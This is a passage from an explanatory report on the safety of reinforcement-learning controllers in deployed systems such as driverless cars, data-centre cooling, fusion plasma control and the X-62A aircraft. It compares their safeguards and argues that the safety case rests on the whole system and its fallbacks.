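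One company's results can't establish the safety of driverless cars in general. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), an early comparison in San Francisco, found that Waymo's cars crashed less often per mile than human ride-hailing drivers, while those of its competitor Cruise crashed considerably more often, even though both companies operated in the same city. Each company had driven only about a million miles or fewer, and most crashes are minor.

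Outsiders can assess the car as a whole, but to assess its reinforcement learning they need data on the learned policy itself. A company could report how often a rule-based check overrides the policy, and how many of those moments end in a crash when replayed in a simulator with the check switched off. It could also change only the learned policy, keep the sensors and checks the same, and compare the two versions.

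### How the protections compare

| Use | Learning after release | Main protection for the policy | Protection outside the learner | What the results leave open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building cooling | Daily, with experiments | Filter based on learned predictions | Old controller and operator's switch | Whether savings last |
| Data-centre cooling | None while running; retraining possible | Penalty, and closeness to past actions | Gradual release, unit by unit | Violations rarer than one in 670 hours |
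| Fusion (TCV) | None | Penalties in the simulator | Automatic limits and shutdown | How often the plasma is lost |
| Flight (X-62A) | Retraining between flights | Simulator tests | Safety trips and safety pilot | Number of trips; flight without a pilot |
| Driving (Waymo) | Through software updates | Not separable from the whole car | Sensors, rules and wider testing | Contribution of reinforcement learning |

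In the cooling, fusion and flight cases, the developers justified release with tests and protection outside the learner, not with a proof that the learned policy was safe. None gave a failure probability δ for a harmful policy or set a limit on the worst few per cent of outcomes. Their approach supports the safety engineers' view that the safety argument must rest on the whole system.

Algorithm designers can still take some credit for this success, because the X-62A's automatic limits follow the same idea as a safety filter. The newer blended version also has a mathematical proof, which covers the filter and the aircraft but not the learned policy.

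The cases are also a favourable selection, because operators chose tasks in which they could hand control back, add units gradually or end the experiment, and developers are more likely to publish trials that went well. The time available for a handover is minutes in a chiller plant and seconds in an aircraft at altitude, but it may be less than a second in a car about to enter a busy junction. Stopping there could also cause the crash it was meant to prevent. A guarantee about the learned policy matters more when the fallback is weaker, because the outcome then depends more on the policy.
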